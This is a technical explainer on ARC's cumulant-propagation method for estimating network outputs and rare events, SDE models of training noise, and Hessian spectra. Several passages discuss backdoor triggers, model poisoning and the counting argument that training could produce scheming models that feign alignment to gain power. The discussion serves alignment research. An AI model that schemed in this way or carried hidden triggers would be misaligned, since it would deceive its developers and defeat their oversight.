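The first-order cumulants of the neurons are their means, and the second-order ones are their covariances. The third and higher ones measure the departure from a Gaussian, and would all be zero if the neurons were jointly Gaussian. ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 as a way to carry cumulants through a calculation step by step, but the version for wide networks needed several new details to be accurate.

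A weight matrix transforms cumulants by a simple rule. If $Z = WX$, then

$$\kappa[Z_{i_1},\dots,Z_{i_r}] = \sum_{j_1,\dots,j_r} W_{i_1j_1}\cdots W_{i_rj_r}\,\kappa[X_{j_1},\dots,X_{j_r}].$$

The same rule shows why the higher cumulants are small in a wide network. The third cumulant of one neuron is a sum of $n$ terms. Each term contains $W^3$, so its size is about $n^{-3/2}$. The terms have random signs, so the sum has size about $\sqrt n\times n^{-3/2} = 1/n$. For groups of distinct neurons, each further order is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. An algorithm that tracks cumulants up to order $K$ and discards the rest therefore has a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$.

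The fourth cumulant of a single neuron contains $W^4$, which is always positive, so its terms don't cancel, and it has size $1/n$, the same as the third. For odd $K$, the algorithm therefore keeps one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of order $K+1$ in which every neuron appears in pairs. For $K=1$, this number is the total variance.

The activation function is harder to handle because it is nonlinear. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, the first of which are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. Cutting this expansion off at a given degree leaves the polynomial that best approximates the function for Gaussian inputs. For two Gaussian neurons, the expansion gives the covariance of their outputs as

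$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,a_k^{(i)}a_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k,$$

where $a_k^{(i)}$ is the average of the $k$-th derivative of $\phi$ over neuron $i$'s distribution.

In the first layer, $a_1 = 0.5$ and $a_2\approx0.28$. At width 256, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 0.125 in magnitude, so the first term is about 0.031 and the second about 0.0006. Stopping after one term therefore causes little error, and the error shrinks as the network widens. But the same formula with $i=j$ gives a neuron's variance. In that case the covariance is 2 and the first term gives 0.5, while the correct answer is 0.68, an error that does not shrink with width.

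Wu and colleagues therefore compute each neuron's variance exactly, do something similar at higher orders, and use the shortened expansion only between different neurons. When they removed this adjustment and the extra number for odd $K$, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

For $K=2$, the algorithm carries a vector of means and a full covariance matrix. The operation counts imply that this takes about as much computation as running 700 samples through a network of width 256 with four hidden layers. The computation grows steeply with $K$, since there are nearly 17 million third-order cumulants at this width and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. From $K=3$ on, storing the cumulants in factorized form cuts the running time by a factor of about $n$ without changing the answer, although the running time then grows with the square of the depth.

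### The theorem and the measurements

To bring the mean squared error down to $\varepsilon^2$, sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each, or $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ in total. Wu and colleagues prove that the factorized algorithm needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$. For example, when $\varepsilon^2$ is slightly below $1/n^{K-1}$, order $K-1$ is not quite accurate enough, so the algorithm needs order $K$, which takes about $n^K$ operations, or about $n/\varepsilon^2$.

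The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of hidden layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not, though the researchers expect the proof to extend.
- The target $\varepsilon^2$ is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, but shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. For looser targets they prove only that the basic algorithm matches sampling.
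- The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be worse.

A theorem about large widths doesn't guarantee anything at a given width, so they also measured the error on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. They used five random networks for each setting and took the average of 17 billion samples as the correct answer. As predicted, the error fell as the networks got wider.

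With two hidden layers at width 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and in some cases the method matched sampling's accuracy with under a hundredth of the operations. With eight layers, it fell behind sampling at $K=4$. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard technique that spreads the sample inputs evenly, improved sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

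These figures count arithmetic operations, and ARC concedes that sampling often does better when measured by running time. Most of that time goes to a small share of the operations, for which the team wrote unoptimized code. The counts also assume the use of software that skips duplicate entries in symmetric arrays, but the team has not written that software. Better engineering could fix both problems, but for now the advantage over sampling is mostly theoretical.

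### Rare outputs

The experiment on rare events matters more for alignment. In a network with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They ran the factorized algorithm with $K=3$, which took about as many operations as drawing 5,695 samples.

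Estimating a probability $p$ from $N$ samples fails once $p$ is below $1/N$. The typical relative error is $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so when $p$ is 100 times smaller than $1/N$, the error is 1,000% and guessing zero would be better. At such probabilities, here about two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. It was more accurate than the alternatives until $p$ was nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$, where no method did much better than guessing zero.

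One of the alternatives used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the final input and then assumed a Gaussian tail. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. A small calculation shows why these matter so much more in the tail. The first correction to the probability that a standardized variable exceeds $t$ is

$$\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

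Suppose the third cumulant $\kappa_3$ is 0.05, so the distribution is slightly lopsided. At $t=0$, the correction changes the probability of exceeding $t$ from 50% to 49.7%. At $t=4.6$, the Gaussian probability is 2.1 in a million, and the correction nearly doubles it. Sampling can also estimate the third cumulant, but Wu and colleagues found that cumulant propagation computed it more accurately.

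The rare event in this experiment was an ordinary neuron reaching an unusually high value, in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution. A backdoor is different because it can leave the first three cumulants almost unchanged. For example, a trigger that occurs in one input in a million and raises the output to 5 standard deviations changes the third cumulant by only about 0.0001.

### Training on the estimate

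The estimates are differentiable, so one can train a network by gradient descent on the estimated loss instead of the loss on sampled examples. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. If a disastrous output has a probability of one in a billion and ordinary training uses 100 million examples, there is about a 90% chance that the output never occurs during training, in which case training never penalizes it. An accurate estimate of the loss would include the disaster's contribution at every step.

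In a small demonstration, they trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. Training on the estimate worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest this may be because the guarantees cover only random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as it learns. Sampling errors are also independent from step to step and tend to cancel out, while the estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time.

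### A public challenge

The error grows with depth, unlike the error from sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most of order $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, and their measurements roughly agree. At $K=3$ and width 256, going from 4 to 32 hidden layers would multiply this bound by about 500.

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to find better estimation algorithms. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first main phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers and a budget of $2.72\times10^{11}$ operations, enough for about 65,000 samples. AIcrowd ranked entries by their squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share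 of the budget they used. The multiplier had a minimum value so that inaccurate entries could not win by using very little compute.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods of Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", though the private re-evaluation that would settle the final ranking was still under way at the time.

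For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now $1/64$, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's method beat sampling. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, so its outcome is not yet known.

Participants have published accounts of Phase 1, but no one has formally reviewed them. One participant summarized these accounts with the help of a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). By this account, the strongest documented entries avoided random sampling. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without added constants doubles its output, so only the input's direction matters, and several teams ran the network on the same fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. They saved computation by skipping neurons that hardly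 ever fired.

The census also describes Team Puffi's improved form of cumulant propagation. The team claims that this method reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's method at $K=3$, but the error was still about eight times that of the fixed directions. In another entry, the team combined the two approaches, using a cumulant calculation up to layer 9 to correct the sampled averages, and reported 18% less error.

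The comparison with plain random sampling is closer. At width 256 and depth 32, jamesrahenry reports a rough tie, with an error ratio of 1.04 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.38). The depth at which sampling overtakes the analytic method rose from below 24 at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. If these measurements are right, width helps the analytic method, as ARC's theory predicts, but a careful choice of inputs can improve sampling more than the theory implied.

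The result counts against ARC's expectation about the best algorithms for random networks, but it doesn't test the claim about rare outputs, because the contest scored averages. An algorithm that estimates averages very well may still be useless for an event it never encounters, and none of the 66,048 directions is likely to trigger a one-in-a-billion failure. ARC also reserves part of the prize money for ideas instead of scores, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

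### The matching sampling principle

ARC's larger claim is that something similar is possible for every network. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for any parameters $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, from which an estimator $G$ can do as well as sampling. If the estimator runs for as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network $M_\theta$, its error must satisfy

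$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)].$$

This would be trivial as stated, because $\pi$ could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, a randomly chosen context $c$, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over contexts, since a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

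The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC does not define this term formally, but it roughly means that the estimator deduces the average from the network's structure. Suppose an estimator has no informative explanation of the network, runs it on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs, and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose starting guess is zero may give an estimate of only $100/2^n$, because nothing it has deduced implies that the other inputs also give 1.

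The argument for the principle is that large deviations have causes. For example, a circuit of logical operations on 100 bits might output 1 only 49% of the time, when it would do so half the time if its parts were independent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, some structure produces it, such as two parts of the circuit sharing inputs, and the explanation can include that structure. It may also be that only 10 of the bits affect the output, in which case the explanation needs to identify them, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of their values.

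This is an intuition rather than a proof, and Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without running any games.

A true version could still be useless if nobody could find the explanation. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the network learns, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, an increase ARC considers small compared with the harm of a catastrophe it could avoid.

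### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so an estimator that works at the start of training might keep working if one could update it after each gradient step. Each update would add "advice", ARC's term for a record of which departures from Gaussian behavior training has made important. The advice would describe the structured part of the weights, and the estimator could still treat the rest as random.

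A simple example shows why the estimator needs advice. Suppose that a trained neuron adds up 20 signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and fires only if all of them are positive. This happens on average once in $2^{20}$ inputs, or about 0.95 times in a million. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 11 in a million, and correcting for the fourth cumulant gives a negative probability. But an estimator told that the neuron requires 20 independent signs to be positive, which is a short piece of advice, can multiply their probabilities and get the exact answer.

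There is some evidence that low-order cumulants are useful beyond random networks. Fischer and colleagues (2022), cited by Wu and colleagues, trained small networks on data sets such as MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, by passing the means and covariances of each class of images through the layers. But recognizing digits is an easy task, and a method that works on typical images may still fail on rare ones.

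An earlier test on trained language models was less encouraging for this approach. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate how often small transformers would produce a particular unlikely token when given random text from a specified distribution. Activation extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or final scores and used its tail to estimate the token's probability, much like the Gaussian method above. Importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the token likely, then corrected the estimate for that selection. Both kinds did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best.

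So on the trained models, searching for bad inputs worked better than extrapolating from typical ones. That advantage disappears if the search can't find bad inputs, which is likely when a trigger works like a password, because a near miss gives no sign of being close. ARC most needs an estimate from the weights for triggers of this kind.

Such triggers are difficult for ARC too. One proposal is to treat the advice as a compressed description of the weights. ARC admits that this doesn't quite work as stated, because a model could begin by applying a one-way function (easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its own weights. The structure that matters would then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights would not reveal it.

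Another obstacle is that the theory needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. Such formulas exist for Gaussian noise and for some games and simulations, but not for what people type into a chatbot. Wu and colleagues list this among their open problems.

They also expect that an estimator for trained or deliberately tampered networks will need the history of the training or tampering. A developer could record that history for its own model. Someone who downloads a model that a stranger may have poisoned has only the final weights, so they can't use "train and explain", which requires following the training run.

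## Stochastic differential equations as models of training noise

Because gradient descent uses random batches, two training runs from the same initial weights can produce different networks. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes the distribution of these outcomes. Theorists have used SDEs to set learning rates and to study which solutions training tends to find among those that fit the data.

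### From random batches to an equation

Suppose the gradients of single examples vary around the average gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ with covariance $C(\theta)$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent examples divides the covariance by $B$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$ plus zero-mean noise with covariance $\eta^2C/B$.

Now take $k$ steps, with $\eta$ so small that the gradient and $C$ barely change along the way. The average movement adds up to $-k\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}$. The batches are independent, so the covariances add up too, to $k\eta^2C/B$. If we measure time as $t = k\eta$, these become $-t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}$ and $t\,(\eta/B)\,C$, and the equation for continuous motion with this drift and this spread is

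$$d\theta = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/B}\;C(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW.$$

The noise $dW$ is equally strong in every direction, and the factor $C^{1/2}$ gives it the same covariance, up to scale, as the real training noise. The batch size enters only through the ratio $\eta/B$.

The derivation assumes small steps, independent batches and noise that matters only through its covariance. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, made it rigorous as a "weak approximation", meaning that if we ran both processes many times and averaged some smooth quantity over the runs, the two averages would differ by at most a constant times $\eta$. The theorem does not cover single runs. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, point out that the proof also needs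 an unrealistically small learning rate, so for ordinary training the equation remains a heuristic that needs testing.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

Larger batches let engineers spread the work over more processors, but they need a different learning rate. When the batch size grows from 256 to 1,024, raising $\eta$ fourfold keeps the SDE the same. With $\eta = 0.1$, four steps at batch size 256 move the parameters by $-0.4\,\nabla\mathcal{L}$ on average, with error covariance $4\times0.1^2\,C/256$. A single step at batch size 1,024 with $\eta = 0.4$ has the same mean and the same covariance, $0.4^2\,C/1{,}024$.

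Engineers used this linear scaling rule before theorists justified it. According to *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017), Krizhevsky seems to have been the first to adopt it, in 2014, and another group later used it to train ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs in one hour. An earlier theoretical argument implied only a twofold increase, because it kept the noise constant per step instead of per example processed.

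For Adam, the learning rate $\eta$ should double when the batch size $B$ rises from 256 to 1,024. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derived an SDE for Adam in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which is the noise level $\sigma \propto 1/\sqrt B$ if noise dominates the gradient. After $k$ steps, the drift is then proportional to $k\eta/\sigma$ and the variance to $k\eta^2$. For the same number of training examples, the larger batch cuts $k$ to a quarter and halves $\sigma$. Doubling $\eta$ therefore keeps both the drift and the variance the same, while quadrupling it would make the variance four times too large.

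Adam's other settings have to change as well. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how many past steps Adam averages over, roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ for each. Each step now covers four times as much data, so Adam has to average over a quarter as many steps, which takes $\beta_1$ from 0.9 to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.996. With a starting value of 0.9, the rule would bring $\beta_1$ to zero at ten times the original batch size, so larger increases have to start with $\beta_1$ closer to 1.

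Malladi and colleagues tested the rule on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192, test accuracy differed by at most 3%. In larger experiments, the gap was at most 1.5% on images and at most 0.5 in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) for two language models, RoBERTa-large and a 12-layer GPT. Others had already found a square-root rule for a related optimizer by experiment, but the SDE also determined how the remaining settings should change.

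*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects to the scaling rule for RMSprop, a simpler relative of Adam, because the rule leaves the SDE unchanged but alters the starting value of one of its variables, and because the SDE applies mainly near the end of training. The paper recommends deriving scaling rules from a property one wants to preserve, such as a bound on the expected loss, rather than from the SDE alone.

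### Where the continuous picture breaks

A one-dimensional valley shows what a large learning rate does. Let the loss be $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, and let the batch noise have variance $s^2/B$. Gradient descent in discrete steps settles into a spread around the minimum with variance

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{B\lambda\,(2-\eta\lambda)}, \qquad\text{while the SDE gives}\qquad \frac{\eta s^2}{2B\lambda}.$$

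At $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ the true variance is 5% larger than the SDE's. At $\eta\lambda = 1$ it is twice as large, and at $\eta\lambda = 2$ gradient descent diverges, while the SDE's variance stays finite. Training often comes close to $\eta\lambda = 2$, which is known as the edge of stability.

Finite steps also change which solutions training reaches, even without noise. Huang and Deng cite a calculation that full-batch gradient descent approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss, $\mathcal{L} + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$, which penalizes large gradients. *Direction Matters* (2020) finds that at a moderate learning rate, SGD fits the flatter directions well but can't settle in the steepest ones. When the rate later drops, SGD finally converges along the steep directions.

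Testing the SDE on a real network is hard, because a direct simulation needs the full gradient and its covariance at very short intervals. Li and colleagues found a method that takes less computation, which combines the gradients of two batches using coefficients such as 2 and $-1$. The coefficients sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, but their squares sum to 5, so the noise has five times the variance. Taking steps a fifth as long restores the correct noise per unit of time. As the coefficients become more extreme and the steps shorter, the procedure converges to the SDE.

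On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the simulated SDE closely tracked ordinary SGD. At batch size 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, it converged to a different path. Li and colleagues had predicted a breakdown there from measurements in a single small-batch run. Their condition is that linear scaling fails once the batch exceeds roughly

$$2B\times\frac{\text{total variance of the batch noise}}{\text{squared length of the average gradient}},$$

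with both quantities measured at batch size $B$. Beyond that point the step is mostly signal, and a longer step is no longer a sum of shorter ones. They chose the factor of 2 by hand, and the theory covers only networks with normalization layers, but this comes close to passing the prediction test. When the rule failed, the accuracy of SGD fell while that of the simulated SDE stayed good.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) is the newest test, and its results are less favourable. It pretrained language models on 1.7 billion tokens, using Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, and Adam for the remaining parameters. Settings were tuned at 128,000 tokens per batch and transferred to batches of up to 2 million. According to the SDE for Muon, the learning rate should grow in proportion to batch size, while a rival theory has it grow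 with the square root. At batch sizes of 1 million tokens and above, both rules did worse than leaving every setting unchanged. The best of 216 candidate rules kept the learning rates fixed and increased Muon's weight decay in proportion to batch size. On an image task, however, the square-root rule came within 0.006 of the loss reached by full retuning.

The SDE's rule did not apply exactly here, because its derivation fixes a mixing constant that the software ties to the momentum. Still, Dang and colleagues give a reason why no single rule may work. In a simplified model, the best exponent for the learning rate rises from one half towards one as a direction's curvature grows relative to its noise, so different directions need different exponents.

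They checked this by increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training, with square-root scaling. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the resulting gap in loss over the next 8% of training. Doing so in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

### Training at a temperature

If the noise had the same variance $c$ in every direction and everywhere, the SDE would describe a particle at temperature $T = \eta c/2B$. In the long run the parameters would follow the Gibbs distribution, with probability proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}/T}$. A valley with loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ at the bottom and curvatures $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ would then have a total probability proportional to

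$$\frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_0/T}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_d}}.$$

Suppose two valleys are equally deep, but one is four times as sharply curved in ten directions. The sharper valley is $\sqrt{4^{10}} = 1{,}024$ times less likely, and would have to be deeper by $6.9\,T$ to be equally likely. Singular learning theory makes a similar tradeoff between loss and complexity, with the number of examples in place of $1/T$. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) makes the connection to Bayesian inference explicit. At the right temperature, the equation samples from the posterior, so the probability of each minimum is proportional to the evidence for it.

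Temperature also determines how long the parameters stay in a valley. The time to cross a barrier of height $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ grows as $e^{\Delta\mathcal{L}/T}$. If the barrier is $10\,T$ high, the exponential factor is about 22,000. Doubling the batch size halves $T$, which makes the escape another 22,000 times slower. In this picture, lowering the learning rate or increasing the batch size during training cools the system. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) notes that the learning rate plays this role only in SGD. In the continuous limit of plain gradient descent, the learning rate drops out of the equation.

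### Why there need be no equilibrium

In real networks, the noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. If its variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature, $s^2 = c\lambda$, then the spread $\eta s^2/2B\lambda$ becomes $\eta c/2B$ in every direction. At a single temperature, the parameters would spread less in the steep directions. Here they spread equally, so they reach higher losses in the steep directions, as if those directions were hotter. Sharp valleys are therefore easier to leave than the Gibbs formula implies. Huang and Deng caution that the match between noise and curvature can be poor in practice.

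If the noise's main directions are tilted relative to the valley's, the parameters reach what physicists call a non-equilibrium steady state. Their density stops changing, but they keep circulating through the valley in a preferred direction, like water in a stirred cup.

The noise also depends on position. With a squared loss, it shrinks as the network's errors shrink, so we can take the temperature to be roughly $a\mathcal{L}$ for some constant $a$. The exponent $\Delta\mathcal{L}/T$ then becomes

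$$\int\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{a\mathcal{L}} = \frac1a\,\ln\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{barrier}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{valley}}}.$$

Mori and colleagues, whom Huang and Deng cite, derived this dependence on the logarithm of the loss. If the valley's loss is zero, the logarithm is infinite and the parameters never leave. A network that fits every example exactly gets a zero gradient from every batch, so once training reaches one perfect solution, batch noise can't move the parameters to another. Adding new random errors to the labels at each step restores the noise, and in some models it causes a slow drift towards flatter solutions. Text is never fully predictable, so language models don't reach zero loss in pretraining and their batch noise persists.

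Some researchers have argued that the noise has heavy tails, with rare long jumps that no Gaussian equation can capture. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3% with the Gaussian noise and 89.4% with SGD, so the exact shape of the noise made little difference in this experiment. Removing the noise had a much larger effect, as gradient descent on the full training set at the same learning rate reached only 75.5%.

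### Gradient descent and random sampling

Alignment researchers care less about the temperature than about which solution training selects. One way to study this is to compare gradient descent with drawing random networks and keeping only those that fit the training set. If gradient descent found each solution as often as this random sampling does, its dynamics would explain little, and the choice would depend on how much of weight space each solution occupies.

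Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 examples and stopping once it classified all of them correctly. They repeated this a million times from different random initial weights and recorded each network's answers on 100 test images. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sets of answers, which they call functions. Randomly sampled weights would almost never fit 10,000 examples, so they used the Gaussian-process limit of a wide network to estimate what random sampling would produce.

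The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the estimate of random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. The functions found with the neural tangent kernel, which is meant to describe gradient descent, covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

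Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's design, rather than SGD, is the main reason networks generalize. This seems to conflict with the 14-point gap between SGD and full-batch training on CIFAR-10, but the tasks differ in difficulty, and they accept that training settings have smaller effects on which functions appear. They also found that changing the batch size under Adam shifted the functions' probabilities and that changing the learning rate could compensate, as one would expect from the SDE.

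The comparison leaves out feature learning because the Gaussian process has a fixed kernel. When features are learned, Bayesian sampling and gradient descent can end with different hidden representations. A more serious limit for alignment is that the comparison counts two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary images, so it would not distinguish a network with a backdoor from a clean one that matches it on those images.

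### Counting possible schemers

In this debate, a scheming AI is one that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a counting argument for expecting schemers in a report. The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form, in which we should expect Xs rather than Ys if a space contains many more Xs and we have no strong reason to expect Ys. Applied to schemers, the argument is that training will probably produce one, because many goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training so that it can gain power later, while only a narrow set of goals is benign.

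Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that it would also predict that neural networks can't generalize, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both.

Mingard's experiment quantifies that objection. If all the functions that fit the training set were equally likely, a network would get about 50 of the 100 test images wrong, but the trained networks got about two wrong. Treating these functions as equally likely therefore predicts very poorly which ones training finds.

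Most replies to the essay did not defend the equal count. One agreed that it was very weak and thought even a looser version of the argument was only weak evidence for scheming. Another objected that engineers had spent years finding ways to avoid overfitting, so their success is little evidence about a problem nobody has yet learned to avoid. Carlsmith welcomed the challenge, though he considers experiments the most promising source of evidence.

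I think Belrose and Pope are right that we shouldn't count every goal as equally likely, but the experiment doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. It replaces the number of goals with the share of weight space that leads to each kind of model, and nobody has measured that share for schemers. It could be large because many goals lead to the same good behaviour in training, or small because planning a deception takes extra machinery. Test accuracy can't settle this, since both kinds of model would give the right answers.

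The SDE contributes less to this debate than terms like "temperature" and "valley" suggest. It would justify weighting solutions by their volume if training reached a Gibbs equilibrium, but the noise in real training does not meet the conditions for one. Even if it did, crossing high barriers could take far longer than any training run, so training might stay near whichever solution it reached early. The equation also contains only the loss and the gradient noise on the training data, so it could favour the flatter or less noisy of two equally accurate models, but that model would not necessarily be the honest one.

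It does suggest an experiment. Researchers once trained an agent on video game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge, so "get the coin" and "go right" both fit the training data. One could train many such agents at several values of $\eta/B$, move the coin, and count how many at each value had learned each goal. If the proportions changed with $\eta/B$, training noise would be influencing which goal an agent learns. If they stayed the same over a wide range, developers could not expect to steer a model away from a bad goal by adjusting the batch size or learning rate.

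## The spectrum of the loss curvature

Whether gradient descent settles into a valley or diverges depends on the valley's curvature, which varies with direction in weight space. The Hessian describes the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. Researchers call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness. For a network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries and would fill about 400 terabytes, so researchers study its spectrum without storing the full matrix.

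### Measuring a matrix too large to store

It is enough to know what the Hessian $H$ does to a vector. For a direction $v$,

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon v)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\epsilon},$$

which requires only two gradients. An exact version, known as Pearlmutter's trick, takes almost as little computation as a single gradient, according to *Neumann Optimizer* (2017).

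The Lanczos method repeatedly applies $H$ to a random starting vector and keeps each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Repeated multiplication most enlarges the vector's components along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is 100 and another is 10, ten multiplications enlarge the first eigenvector's component relative to the second's by a factor of $10^{10}$. After $m$ steps, a small $m\times m$ matrix describes how $H$ acts within these $m$ directions, and its extreme eigenvalues are close to those of $H$.

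Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used the same procedure to estimate the whole spectrum. A random vector has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along each eigenvector of $H$, so the distribution of its squared length over the eigenvalues approximates the spectrum. The small matrix summarizes that distribution with $m$ weighted points. Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 steps and averaged over several random starts. On a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough for the spectrum to be computed exactly, the area between the estimated and true density curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. For ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, running the procedure from a single random start took about half as long as training the model.

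### The bulk near zero and the outliers

Sagun and colleagues had already studied small two-layer classifiers. They found that almost all the eigenvalues lay in a bulk near zero, and that the number of outliers was roughly one less than the number of classes. In 2018, Papyan used the Lanczos approach on small subsets of two standard image datasets. Ghorbani and colleagues extended the measurements to networks with over 10 million parameters and found that many, but not all, of Sagun's observations still held.

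A rough argument explains the number of outliers. Near a good fit, the Hessian of a classifier with $C$ classes is close to the Gauss–Newton matrix

$$G = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big)J_i,$$

where $p_i$ holds the predicted class probabilities for example $i$ and $J_i$ the derivatives of the $C$ raw scores with respect to the parameters. The probabilities sum to one, so the matrix in the middle has at most $C-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. If $J_i$ were the same for every example, $G$ would have at most $C-1$ nonzero eigenvalues too, or nine for ten classes. In practice the examples differ, which spreads small amounts of curvature over many other directions and creates the bulk.

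The limited rank of $G$ also explains why so much of the bulk lies near zero. Each example adds at most $C-1$ to the rank, so 50,000 images in ten classes give $G$ at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues. With 10 million parameters, at least 95.5% of the eigenvalues of $G$ are exactly zero. The Marchenko–Pastur law also predicts zeros when there are more dimensions than samples, but the rest of the bulk has a heavier tail than the law predicts. The law's assumptions fail because gradients differ in size between layers and the gradients of all the weights leading into one neuron share a factor.

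Unlike a covariance matrix, a Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at initialization and disappeared within the first 1% of training. Random matrix models of loss landscapes, which Huang and Deng review, predict a similar change, from a broad semicircular bulk that extends below zero at high loss to a positive bulk with outliers above it at low loss.

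The outliers also depend on the network's design. In networks without batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's values over a batch, Ghorbani and colleagues saw large outliers appear quickly. The gradient concentrated in the corresponding directions, and training slowed down. With batch normalization, the outliers and the gradient concentration were almost absent.

### Why sharpness stops at $2/\eta$

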